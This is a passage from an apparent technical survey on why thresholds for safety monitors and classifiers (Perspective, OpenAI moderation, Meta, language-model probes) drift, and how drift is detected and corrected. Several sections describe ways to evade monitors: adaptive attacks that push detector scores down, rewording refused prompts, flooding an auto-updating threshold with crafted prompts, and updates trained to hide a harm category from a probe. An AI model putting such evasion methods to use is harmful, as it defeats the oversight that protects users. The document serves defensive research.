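The study did not compare the scores with human judgements, so it doesn't show how well Perspective ranked German tweets against one another. If it ranked them well, a higher threshold for German would have removed the extra flags. Other languages may need a lower threshold. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

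### Old texts and a retrained model

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, and users could not keep an older version. Jigsaw announced some changes in an online group but said it could not notify users of every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of these updates by rescoring old texts.

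RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web for testing whether language models produce toxic text. Its creators scored the sentences with Perspective before September 2020 and chose 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. The table compares those scores with scores from February 2023.

| Threshold | Sentences at or above it, 2020 | Sentences at or above it, 2023 | Change |
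|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75,000 | 50,743 | −32% |
| 0.50 | 50,000 | 24,947 | −50% |
| 0.75 | 25,000 | 5,228 | −79% |

The fall was largest at the strictest threshold, but the creators selected the sentences by their old scores, which exaggerates the fall. The top quarter included many harmless sentences that the old version had scored too high, and almost any new version with different errors would score them lower. For example, a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and one about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The drop in flags on ordinary comments was probably smaller, and part of it was an improvement.

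Each sentence in the collection is split into a prompt and a continuation. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts dropped below the threshold, while 232 rose above it. The average prompt score fell by 0.10, less than 0.4 standard deviations of the old scores. Perspective's threat score changed about twice as much as its toxicity score, as measured by Wasserstein distance.

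The retraining also affected HELM, a public benchmark that used Perspective to compare language models. HELM scored each model's outputs only once, when it added the model, so its ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models in April 2023, the share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank.

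OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the most, from 35th place to 23rd, although its share of toxic outputs fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. This small change moved it twelve places because many models had nearly the same share. The ranking was fragile because drift between versions of Perspective was larger than the differences between neighbouring models. This result concerns the ranking of whole models, not alarms on individual comments. To catch such changes, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring a fixed set of texts whenever a benchmark adds a model.

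Wikipedia's ORES service scored edits for signs of vandalism. Wikimedia's *More/better model information and "threshold optimizations"* explained in 2017 that programs could avoid outdated thresholds by requesting from ORES the threshold that would catch 90% of damaging edits. That threshold was 0.148 in the version then in use and 0.093 in the next one. According to each version's statistics, a program with 0.148 written into its code would have caught 90.8% of damaging edits with the old version but only 83.8% with the new one. The announcement doesn't explain whether the scores themselves had changed or only the method of testing them.

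### Replacing Perspective

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective's last day is 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another service. Many researchers will lose a tool they relied on. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data.

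After Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to compare it with a replacement on new text. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. A website could score the same texts with a new monitor and find the threshold that flags the same share of them as its Perspective threshold did. The archive contains identifiers instead of the texts, so the website would first have to retrieve the original datasets, some of which may no longer be complete. It would also need to check the new threshold on its own comments, because the datasets may contain a different mix of text.

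Moderation API, one company selling a replacement for Perspective, tells Perspective users to keep their existing thresholds because both services return scores from 0 to 1. But scores in the same range are not necessarily equivalent, as monitors A and B showed. The company also offers to check its scores against a customer's historical data, which could reveal a mismatch before the customer switches.

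### OpenAI's moderation endpoint

OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service that scores text and images in thirteen categories, such as harassment and violence. It also returns a yes-or-no flag for each category, so developers don't have to set their own thresholds. They can still do so, but OpenAI states in its current guide that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and that custom policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time".

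OpenAI has also tried to make such resets less necessary. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), it promised scores that better represent the probability of a violation and would be "significantly more consistent" across future models. Making scores better represent probabilities is probability calibration, whereas "recalibration" in the guide means adjusting a policy that uses the scores.

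Better probability calibration would help, but it can't keep the false-positive rate fixed when the model improves. Suppose harm is rare and a weak but calibrated model never scores an item above 0.5, so it raises no false alarms at a threshold of 0.5. A stronger calibrated model might score some items at 0.6, and about four in ten of those would be benign. Its false-positive rate would be higher at the same threshold, even though both models are calibrated.

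OpenAI's promise of consistency may not have been tested yet, because its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) still describes the model released in September 2024. For each category, the document reports the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking, which ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. It gives no score distributions or error rates at particular thresholds, so developers have to measure those on their own data.

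Hartmann and colleagues criticise the service because developers request the model by the name "omni-moderation-latest", which could refer to a different model after an update. OpenAI states in its document that the dated version is available through its API, so developers may be able to avoid unexpected changes by requesting it. They would still need a new threshold if OpenAI withdrew that version.

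### Meta's threshold changes

Meta's classifiers automatically remove some Facebook and Instagram posts when their confidence that a post breaks the rules is above a set threshold. Meta lowered these thresholds after the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, describes the change in *Al-Shifa Hospital* and *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*. The change applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages and covered four policies: violent and graphic content, hate speech, violence and incitement, and bullying and harassment. Meta told the Board that it had prioritised safety during a surge in violent content, at the risk of more wrongful removals. It had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December.

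According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, Meta lowered its threshold for offensive content in the region from 80% to 40%, then to 25% for the Palestinian areas. A Meta spokesperson told the Journal that more comments from Palestinians broke the company's rules.

If Meta's scores were calibrated probabilities, three quarters of the comments scoring exactly 25% would follow the rules. But the number of comments wrongly affected depends on how many scored between 25% and 80%, and on how many of those broke the rules. Nobody outside Meta can calculate that number without the score distribution and human labels.

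The Board's two cases don't clearly show harm from the lower thresholds, even though the Board overturned Meta's original removal in both. In one, an automated system removed an Instagram video showing dead and injured people after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Meta then rejected the user's appeal automatically because its classifiers gave "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. With a score that high, the system might have removed it under the old threshold too. Meta later said it could not tell whether the video showed internal organs, which was the basis for the removal.

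The other case concerned a Facebook video of a woman being taken hostage. Meta had put a copy in a bank that its systems use to find and remove matching videos. It removed the post under its policy on dangerous organisations, which was not one of the four policies with lower thresholds. The removal therefore probably had nothing to do with a classifier threshold. Meta restored both videos with warning screens after the Board selected the cases.

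Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases from more than 60 countries in a report on Meta's suppression of content supporting Palestinians. It cautions that the cases are not necessarily representative. They are evidence of consequences for users, but calculating a false-positive rate would also require knowing how many acceptable posts Meta left up. The total also doesn't show how many removals resulted from the lower thresholds.

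Meta changed its thresholds deliberately, whereas Perspective's users kept theirs while the scores moved. Either kind of change can alter the number of removals, as can a surge in violent posts. To separate these causes, an investigator would need the dates and values of the thresholds, the scores of a fixed set of posts before and after the change to detect changes in the classifier, and human labels for a sample of new posts to detect changes in what people were posting.

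In January 2025, Meta moved its thresholds in the other direction. Its chief executive, Zuckerberg, announced that Meta would require "much higher confidence" from its filters before removing content. He called this a trade-off, saying Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but wrongly remove fewer posts. He gave no figures for the old or new thresholds. Meta also stopped using the filters to look for less serious violations unless a user reported a post, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Meta would more often require several reviewers to agree before a removal. Because Meta announced these changes together, a later fall in removals or mistakes would not show how much the higher thresholds contributed.

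## Evidence from anomaly detection and security

Anomaly detection means finding items that do not fit a normal pattern, such as fraudulent payments, failing machines or intruders on a network. Like a safety monitor, an anomaly detector looks for items that are rare and unlike one another, few of which are labelled. Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis point out in *Quantifying the Confidence of Anomaly Detectors in Their Example-Wise Predictions* that nobody lets expensive equipment break down just to see how it behaves. Developers therefore usually set the threshold on normal data, or on unlabelled data with an estimate of the share of anomalies.

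In *Should I Raise the Red Flag?*, Zohrevand and Glässer (2019) review the false-alarm problem in security systems. They warn that a slightly mistuned threshold can cause a huge number of false alarms or make a detector routinely miss attacks. Because many unusual events are harmless, a detector can be good at finding anomalies but bad at finding attacks.

Despite this, researchers often compare detectors without setting a threshold. Boniol and co-authors tested evaluation measures for time-series detectors under noise, misalignments and different proportions of anomalies. They found AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve more suitable than measures that need a threshold. Using these measures is reasonable for benchmarks, where a badly chosen threshold can make a good detector look poor, but an operator still has to choose a threshold.

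### Keeping a score's meaning when the detector changes

Berlin, who works at Cisco AI Defense, proposed a method in July 2026 for security teams that retrain their detectors constantly to keep up with new attacks. Because each retraining can break rules that customers have built on the old scores, the team also publishes a second score that always corresponds to the same false-positive rate. It works as follows:

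1. The team runs the new detector on a large set of benign items and sorts their scores from highest to lowest.
2. It labels each score with the false-positive rate that a threshold there would give. The 597th highest of 59,706 scores, for example, gets a label of about 1%.
3. It joins these points with straight lines, which gives a threshold for every rate in between.
4. It converts each rate into a published score using a fixed table, in which 10% becomes 0.10, 1% becomes 0.30, 0.1% becomes 0.50 and 0.01% becomes 0.70. Between these entries the published score follows the logarithm of the rate, so 0.3% becomes about 0.40.
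5. It combines the two conversions into one lookup from the detector's score to the published score, and ships that lookup with the detector.

After each retraining, the team repeats the process with the new detector's scores but keeps the table in step 4. A customer who blocks everything at 0.50 or above should still block about 0.1% of benign items, even if the detector's own threshold for that rate has changed.

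Berlin tested the method on the credit-card fraud data. The last column gives the false-positive rate on 139,315 benign transactions that he had not used to build the lookup.

| Target false-positive rate | Threshold on the detector's score | Published score | Rate on new transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0008 | 0.10 | 10.05% |
| 1% | 0.0036 | 0.30 | 1.02% |
| 0.1% | 0.0207 | 0.50 | 0.10% |
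| 0.01% | 0.9993 | 0.70 | 0.009% |

The detector's scores are extremely compressed only at the bottom of the scale. About 99.9% of benign transactions score below 0.0207, so the first three thresholds all lie in about the lowest 2% of the scale. The other 0.1% of benign transactions are spread over the rest, and raising the threshold from 0.0207 to 0.9993 only lowers the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01%. A small change in the scores would therefore have little effect on the false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 but a large effect at 0.0036. A single measure of compression for the whole detector, such as AUTC, cannot show this difference.

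The logistic function accounts for only part of the uneven spacing between thresholds. Undoing it still leaves gaps of about 1.5, 1.8 and 11 units. The last gap is so wide because the detector scores a few legitimate transactions almost the same as fraud.

Berlin's lookup evens out the spacing between thresholds. The gaps of 0.0028 between the first two and 0.98 between the last two both become 0.20. The ranking stays the same apart from any ties. The published scores can also stay distinct when rounded to two decimal places, whereas rounding the original scores would have turned both 0.0008 and 0.0036 into 0.00. But drift in the detector's own scores causes as many false alarms on the published scale as on the original one.

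Berlin avoided boosted trees because they can produce tied scores, which no lookup can separate. Ties may also affect the last row of the table. Berlin states that 24 benign transactions share the highest score, which should make a rate of 0.01% impossible, yet he reports that rate on the same data. The two figures cannot both be right for the same set of scores, so the 0.9993 threshold is less trustworthy than the other three.

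The experiment used one detector and one split of the data, and Berlin did not retrain the detector to check that the published thresholds still worked. The method should preserve the false-positive rates after retraining, provided the benign items remain representative, but it does not guarantee the detection rate. This detector caught 83% of fraud at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and a worse successor could catch much less at the same false-positive rate.

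For language-model monitors, the method handles model updates very well. When a company updates the model that a probe reads, it can run its stored benign prompts through the new model and rebuild the lookup before release. The method handles changing traffic less well. Berlin assumes that attacks change quickly while benign data stay fairly stable, and he acknowledges that a change in legitimate behaviour alters the false-positive rate at every threshold. Chatbot users do change what they ask, and Tehabsim and colleagues found false-positive rates several times the target when the benign prompts merely came from a different source.

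### A classifier whose scores never reached the threshold

A medical study is an unusually clear case of compression. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of Ischemic Core/Penumbra—Bearing NCCT Slice Classification* (Ghosal, Ghosal and Lou, 2026) tested whether classifiers could find stroke damage in brain CT images after artificial noise was added. The test set had 809 image slices from ten patients, and 242 slices showed damage. The study ran an archived classifier both directly on the noisy images and after a separate network had removed some of the noise. It also trained new classifiers on noisy images.

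The table gives the range of results over five noise levels. The "reset threshold" is the highest threshold that caught at least 90% of damaged slices in a separate group of ten patients.

| Classifier | AUROC | Caught at 0.5 | False positives at 0.5 | Caught at reset threshold | False positives at reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, direct | 0.83–0.94 | 0–13% | 0% | 98–100% | 63–95% |
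| Old, after noise removal | 0.66–0.85 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| New, direct | 0.92–0.93 | 66–69% | 5–7% | 95% | 32–33% |

After noise removal, the old classifier flagged nothing at a threshold of 0.5. Its highest score for any damaged slice was 0.189, and the median score for damaged slices was between 0.00001 and 0.001, depending on the noise level. At the two noisiest settings, it still ranked the slices fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.85. At the other three settings, it also ranked them poorly, so low scores were only part of the problem.

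The direct results isolate the effect better. At one noise level, with a threshold of 0.5, the old classifier had an AUROC of 0.937 and caught 13% of damaged slices, while the new classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.928 and caught about two thirds. Someone choosing by AUROC would have picked the old classifier, even though it caught far fewer damaged slices.

This failure came from a badly placed threshold, though, not from drift. Nobody had chosen the 0.5 threshold for this task. Ghosal and colleagues could not find out what data or labels the old classifier had been trained on, or rule out that its training data included the test patients. A language-model monitor could fail in the same way if a developer applied a guard model to a policy it was not trained for and kept its default threshold.

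Resetting the threshold did not fix the old classifier. The new thresholds were tiny, some below one in a million, and they flagged most of the healthy slices. They were meant to catch 90% of damaged slices but caught at least 98%, so they were too low for the new patients. With ten patients in each group, a few unusual ones could have caused this. The result still shows that compressed scores are not always easy to fix, because a threshold chosen on a small sample may not work for the next one.

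### Fixed and re-tuned thresholds in face matching

Police may search for a face from a surveillance camera in a gallery of known people. The software returns the closest match with a similarity score, and the operator needs a threshold to decide whether the person is in the gallery. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) set a threshold of 0.495 on clear photographs and kept it fixed while they blurred the search photos or reduced their resolution. For comparison, they also used the correct answers to re-tune the threshold for each condition so that the two kinds of error were equally common.

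These results are for the gallery used to set the fixed threshold. Accuracy is the average of the share of enrolled people accepted and the share of unenrolled people rejected.

| Search photo | Enrolled people accepted, fixed threshold | Accuracy, fixed threshold | Re-tuned threshold | Accuracy, re-tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.495 | 99.8% |
| Moderately blurred | 33.0% | 66.5% | 0.368 | 91.1% |
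| Moderately low resolution | 33.0% | 66.5% | 0.373 | 89.4% |
| Very low resolution | 0.9% | 50.4% | 0.322 | 64.8% |

The comparison separates losses caused by the threshold from losses caused by weaker ranking. Moderate blur lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points at the fixed threshold. Re-tuning recovered 24.6 of those points, so about three quarters of the loss came from the threshold. At very low resolution, re-tuning recovered only 14.4 of the 49.4 points lost, so most of the loss came from weaker ranking. The split is approximate because equalising the two errors does not give quite the highest possible accuracy. A threshold problem is therefore easiest to see when the inputs have changed moderately, because after a severe change the ranking may be too weak for a better threshold to help much.

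The software separated the two groups almost perfectly on clear photos, but the threshold still failed on blurred ones. Blur lowered enrolled people's scores by more than the available margin, which fits the relative-margin objection.

Photo quality affected the best threshold far more than gallery size did. On clear photos, increasing the gallery from 2,500 to 12,500 people raised the best threshold only from 0.472 to 0.495. However, all the galleries were tiny compared with those police use, and the study used photos from one demographic group and lowered their quality artificially.

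Pangelinan and colleagues recommend replacing the threshold with a vote. Ten separately trained versions of the software search the gallery, and the operator accepts a match only if all ten return the same person. On degraded photos, this was about as accurate as the re-tuned threshold, without any tuning. But the vote's operating point also drifts. In the same gallery, the share of enrolled people accepted fell from 100% on clear photos to 33% at very low resolution, and the share of other people wrongly accepted fell from 6.1% to 1.6%. Both false-positive rates would be far too high for most safety monitors. The vote also relies on having thousands of possible wrong answers, which make it unlikely that all ten versions return the same one. Monitors that choose only between "safe" and "unsafe" could easily make the same mistake.

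For language-model monitors, the closest parallel is a translated or disguised harmful request that produces a weaker signal. The fixed threshold in face matching missed people, and some of the monitors that Luo and colleagues tested on new prompts similarly missed harmful ones.

### How much a threshold varies when nothing has changed

False-positive rates can vary even without drift. Samaraweera and Shekhar (2026), in *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation*, studied a detector of watermarks, statistical patterns that a provider hides in a model's choice of words. They set the threshold on 200 unmarked responses, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate, and measured the actual rate on 800 others. Over 20 random splits of the same 1,000 responses, the rate averaged 4.8% but ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%. The detector caught an average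 of 78% of watermarked responses, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

Chance explains nearly all of this variation in the false-positive rate, which the paper describes as drift. All the responses came from one fixed pool, so only the choice of sample differed. With 200 responses to set the threshold and 800 to test it, sampling alone predicts a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points, and the observed figure was 1.8. This sampling variation carries over directly to safety monitors because it depends only on the number of benign items and the target rate.

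*A Few Large Shifts* reports the same effect for its detector of adversarial images. At a 5% target, the false-positive rate had a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points with 100 benign images and 0.6 with 1,000. The reported 0.25 points for 2,500 images is too low, because each sample was half of the same pool of 5,000 and the samples overlapped heavily. Independent samples of that size would give a standard deviation of about 0.44 points.

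Perini and colleagues measure this instability for individual items. They define a detector's confidence in a prediction as the chance that it would make the same prediction if retrained on a new sample from the same population. They argue that AUROC does not measure this, because a retrained detector could swap two anomalies in its ranking and keep the same AUROC.

Their method first estimates how likely a random item is to score no higher than the item in question. If the item outscores t of the n training items, the estimate is (t + 1)/(n + 2). The method then uses the binomial distribution to calculate how often the item would still be above the threshold in a new sample of n items. Suppose a developer expects 5% of items to be anomalies and flags the top 5%. An item that outscores 96% of the training data is flagged. With 1,000 training items, the method gives about a 91% chance that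 the item would also be flagged using a new sample of the same size. With 100, the chance is only about 45%.

Perini and colleagues tested the method by retraining three kinds of detector on 1,000 random subsets of each of 21 datasets. In 52 of 63 comparisons, the formula predicted how often a label would stay the same better than assuming that labels never change. The improvement was modest, with an average squared error of 0.020 for the formula and 0.027 for the assumption. The second figure implies that labels changed in at most about 16% of retrainings on average, so most labels must have been fairly stable.

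If the training data contain only normal items, the threshold is the highest score among them. For an item that scores above this threshold, the formula gives a confidence that approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as the training set grows. This is too low for an obvious anomaly. Because the formula uses only ranks, rescaling the scores doesn't change the confidence, which is an advantage over a raw margin. But the formula also gives the same confidence to an item barely above the highest normal score and to one far above it.

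Two related papers extend the idea. *A Ranking Stability Measure for Quantifying the Robustness of Anomaly Detection Methods* (Perini, Galvin and Vercruyssen) measures how consistently a detector ranks items when its data change slightly, and proposes reporting this alongside AUROC. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection* (Perini and Davis) lets a detector abstain on items whose predictions are unstable. The operator of a language-model monitor could send such items to a slower check. All of this work deals with resampling from the same population, so a prediction that is perfectly stable by this standard can still change when users begin to ask different questions.

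### Changing benign data and attackers who adapt

Drift can raise the false-positive rate far more than sampling error can. *A Few Large Shifts* also took a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate on clean images and applied it to harmless images altered in ordinary ways. Changes in brightness and contrast left the rate near 5%, while blur raised it to 6.5%, heavy noise to 35%, and pixelation to 79%. Setting a new threshold for each kind of altered image brought all five rates back to between 4.5% and 5.4%, but the paper does not report how many attacks the detector caught at the new thresholds.

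Another experiment in the paper shows that this can have a drawback. It used a related score that requires the original image for comparison, so it is a research tool, not a usable detector. A threshold set only on cropped images wrongly flagged 27% of mirrored images and 22% of noisy ones. Setting the threshold on all three kinds together brought each false-alarm rate close to 5%, but reduced the share of attacks caught from 96% to 88%. A chatbot company faces the same tradeoff when it adds more varied benign prompts to the data it uses to set its threshold.

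Attackers can also design their attacks to evade the detector. With the threshold set at a 5% false-positive rate, the image classifier and the detector together withstood 99.3% of attacks by a standard method that doesn't take the detector into account. When the attack was also designed to lower the detector's score, they withstood only 21% to 23%. Lowering the threshold until the detector flagged half of all clean images raised this to between 69% and 75%. The attack didn't affect the clean images, so an operator who watched only the false-positive rate would not have noticed it.

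These attackers had full access to the classifier and the detector, which users of a commercial chatbot do not have. Users can still see which prompts the system refuses and reword them until one gets through. A margin measured on old attacks, even if it is compared with past drift, cannot predict how far a determined user will push the score down.

Attackers can also exploit a threshold that updates automatically. Zohrevand and Glässer describe an attacker who knows that a system adjusts its threshold to recent data and feeds it fake events that are unusual but still acceptable, until the threshold has moved far enough for a real attack to pass. A language-model monitor that flags only a tiny share of prompts would be especially vulnerable. If an operator resets the threshold every day to flag the top 0.1% of a million prompts, about 1,000 prompts determine where it falls. A coordinated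 group could send 1,000 harmless prompts written to score very high, which would take up almost all of the flagged 0.1% and push the threshold above the scores of harmful requests. An operator who resets thresholds on live traffic therefore has to limit how much any group of users can contribute to the sample.

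## Tests of ways to keep a threshold valid after deployment

A deployer who expects drift can check the threshold regularly, reset it when it fails, or make it stricter than necessary from the start so that it still works after some drift. Benign prompts are enough to check or restore a false-positive rate, because the rate is calculated only from them. Checking for missed harm requires labelled harmful prompts, which are scarcer.

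### Checking the threshold on stored prompts

After an update to the underlying model, a deployer can rerun the benign prompts used to set the threshold and see how their scores have changed. Shire and Kim tested several such checks on their first set of updates. They placed probes at many layers of each model, which gave 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. In about 103 of these, which they call damaged, the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

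Their own check uses only the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores before and after the update. It treats the scores as normally distributed, estimates the share above the threshold each time, and raises a flag if the estimate has at least doubled or halved. Suppose the threshold is 2.33, the mean rises from 0 to 0.3 and the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.1. The estimated false-positive rate then rises from 1% to 3.3%, so the check raises a flag.

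| Check | Data needed | Damaged cells flagged | Sound cells cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated false-positive rate | Stored benign prompts | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count above the threshold | Stored benign prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for changed scores | Stored benign prompts | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Fall in AUROC | Labelled benign and harmful prompts | 1.9% | 100% |

The AUROC check, which uses Duan's criteria for a damaged probe, flagged only two cells. The general test, Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS), measures the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of scores. It reacts to any change, including changes among low-scoring prompts far from the threshold, so it flagged almost half of the sound cells.

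The direct count was no more reliable overall than the estimate. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, only about ten prompts score above the threshold, so the count varies a lot by chance. The estimate uses all 1,000 scores but depends on their roughly following a normal curve. The estimate did worst on the update to Qwen2.5, where it flagged an average of only 1 of about 3 damaged layers.

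A check on benign prompts cannot detect that harmful prompts now score lower. Shire and Kim showed this by training updates that hid one category of harm from the probe. Some of these updates passed both the AUROC check and the estimated-rate check. A further check on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category flagged all eight cases in which the stronger version of this attack had hidden a category. However, Shire and Kim designed that check after seeing the attack's results, and it covers only the categories for which the deployer has labelled harmful prompts.

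### Resetting the threshold

To reset a threshold, the deployer scores the stored benign prompts with the new model and finds the value that gives the target false-positive rate. For 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, this is the tenth-highest score. Berlin's method does the same for every false-positive rate at once. In the nine main cells of their first phase, Shire and Kim found that resetting brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Fresh benign prompts from the same source worked about as well.

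Those figures are averages over many splits of the data, but after a single reset on 1,000 prompts, sampling error alone would usually leave the true rate between 0.5% and 1.7%.

Resetting does not always restore detection. After the update from the base Mistral-7B to its instruct version, the reset threshold caught 62.6% of the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, down from 71.3%. Resetting also left this model's detection rate below its original level on Aegis 2.0. In the other seven cells, detection stayed close to its original level or rose. When detection stays low after a reset, the scores of the updated model's highest-scoring benign prompts overlap more with those of its harmful prompts, and the deployer needs a better probe.

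The deployer has to keep the prompts as well as their scores, because the old scores can't be used with a new model. The prompts must be protected from tampering and resemble current traffic. Shire and Kim cite *The Base Case*, which found that resetting the threshold on prompts from a different population left the false-positive rate off target.

*The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) changed only the date in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's text. It tested probes at all 28 layers of a small Llama model, with thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate at one date. In the first 14 layers, the average false-positive rate stayed between 0.6% and 1.3% whatever the date, but there were large shifts in the deeper layers. A deployer who replays stored prompts with an old system prompt could therefore set the wrong threshold for live traffic.

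Shire and Kim also tried keeping the old probe and threshold and fitting a map from the new model's internal states back to the old model's. AUROC held up, as it had without the map, but the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests of one kind of map and 13 of 27 tests of another.

### Why matching ranks on live traffic can fail

A deployer without stored benign prompts might use unlabelled traffic instead. If the old threshold was at the 14th-highest of 1,000 scores, the deployer could put the new one at the 14th-highest score after the update. In Shire and Kim's tests, this kept the false-positive rate between 0.98 and 1.09 times its target when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update.

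The method keeps the total number of alarms constant, which is a mistake when the share of harmful items changes. Suppose 10 of the first 1,000 prompts are harmful, and the monitor flags 4 of them along with 10 benign prompts. If 50 of the next 1,000 are harmful, the monitor still flags only 14 prompts, so it can catch at most 28% of the harmful ones. If 250 are harmful, it can catch at most 5.6%.

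The measured results were close to these ceilings, and the monitor became less sensitive as misuse increased. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, detection on the Aegis 2.0 cells fell to between 20.5% and 22.9%, and the false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target. At a harmful share of 25%, detection was 3.7% to 5.0%.

This matters more when the harmful share of traffic is large relative to the false-positive target. If harmful prompts rise from 0.01% to 0.05% of traffic and the target is 1%, the extra prompts barely affect the ranks. If misuse rises to 0.5% of traffic and the target is 0.1%, it would badly distort the threshold.

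Recomputing the probe's standardisation on live traffic fared worse. The original standardisation used equal numbers of benign and harmful prompts, so its zero point lay between the two groups. Live traffic is mostly benign, so recomputing moves the zero point to the average benign prompt, which raises every benign score. False-positive rates reached 4.7 to 24.4 times their target, and in eight of nine cells recomputing was worse than doing nothing.

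### Conformal prediction and risk control

Conformal prediction can guarantee a threshold's average false-positive rate without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. Suppose a deployer has scored 99 benign prompts and a new benign prompt arrives. If all 100 were equally likely to arrive in any order, the new one has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest. A monitor that flags only prompts scoring above all 99 therefore has an average false-positive rate of 1%, ignoring ties.

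The guarantee assumes that the order of the prompts does not matter, which statisticians call exchangeability. In practice, the prompts used to set the threshold have to be like those that arrive in deployment, so the guarantee does not cover drift.

The method is often used to produce a set of labels instead of an alarm. It scores how badly each possible label fits an item and keeps every label that scores below a threshold. Coverage is the share of items whose set contains the true label. A monitor can abstain when the set contains both "safe" and "unsafe", or neither.

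Conformal risk control extends the idea to other error rates, provided they only rise or only fall as the threshold moves. For false alarms, the deployer picks the most sensitive threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ target,

where n is the number of benign items and k is how many of them the threshold flags. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next item is a false alarm. With 999 benign items and a 1% target, the threshold may flag nine of them. With fewer than 99 items, no threshold meets the condition.

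This limits the false-positive rate only on average over the samples a deployer might draw, so a particular deployer's rate can exceed 1%. A stronger version keeps the rate within the limit for, say, 95% of samples. By an exact binomial calculation, at most four of the same 999 items can then be flagged, so the threshold is stricter and the monitor detects less.

Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions in a paper for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They counted a false alarm whenever the monitor flagged any turn of a safe conversation or any step of a correct maths solution. This gives the error rate for a whole conversation, which matters more to a user than the rate per turn. False-alarm rates stayed within their limits on both kinds of data. The single threshold also detected errors earlier than a method that trains a separate estimator for each step. It flagged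 incorrect maths solutions about halfway through.

The guarantee on false alarms did not ensure good detection. A classifier trained to spot harm token by token caught nearly all the unsafe replies in one dataset, while Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations in another. In the maths test, with a false-alarm limit of 30%, a dedicated checking model caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while a monitor based on the token probabilities of the model that wrote them caught about half. Schirmer and colleagues' method can limit missed detections instead, but the false-alarm rate then rises to whatever level is needed to meet that limit with the signal being used.

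They assumed that calibration and deployment data were alike, so their results do not show how a threshold holds up under drift. Gao found that on new tasks for AI agents, thresholds meant to allow a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. In another test, Gao had only 23 independent benign cases, fewer than the 29 needed to certify a 10% limit at 95% confidence. The monitor raised no alarms, and Gao counted this as an abstention instead of reporting a false-alarm rate of zero.

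### Detecting a shift during use

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested whether a detector could identify drift as prompts arrived. Each test stream had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 from a shifted set, such as paraphrased harmful requests or published jailbreaks. The detector used the KS test to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200. The experiment had 800 cells in total, covering four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift.

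The detector succeeded in 694 cells (86.8%), raising an alarm after the shift and none on a matching stream without a shift. It never missed a shift altogether. The other 106 cells had false alarms before the shift, on the unshifted stream, or both. With the shorter window, successful alarms came about 40 prompts after the shift on average.

This was an easy test because the earlier prompts were all benign and the shifted ones were mostly harmful. A monitor in public use would rarely see such an abrupt change. In a simulation where only some of the new prompts were shifted, the KS detector caught 80% of the shifts only when at least 20% of the new prompts were shifted. A cumulative-sum detector, which adds up small deviations over time, caught 80% when only 4% were shifted, after about 930 prompts. Its false-alarm rate on varied benign traffic is unclear, since it was 100% in one run and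 6.6% in another.

The KS detector also raised alarms when benign traffic became more varied. When Leong replaced the uniform benign prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and long conversations, the detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting its alarm level on similar mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. This agrees with Shire and Kim's result for the same test. A change in the scores is therefore a reason to measure the monitor's false-positive rate, but it isn't evidence that the threshold has failed.

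Successful attacks were the hardest to detect. When adversarial strings lowered the scores of harmful prompts into the normal range for benign prompts, the detector monitoring the targeted classifier missed the attack in 38 of 40 streams. Comparing that classifier with Llama Guard, which the attack had not targeted, flagged 37 of 49 such prompts.

### What adaptation did not recover

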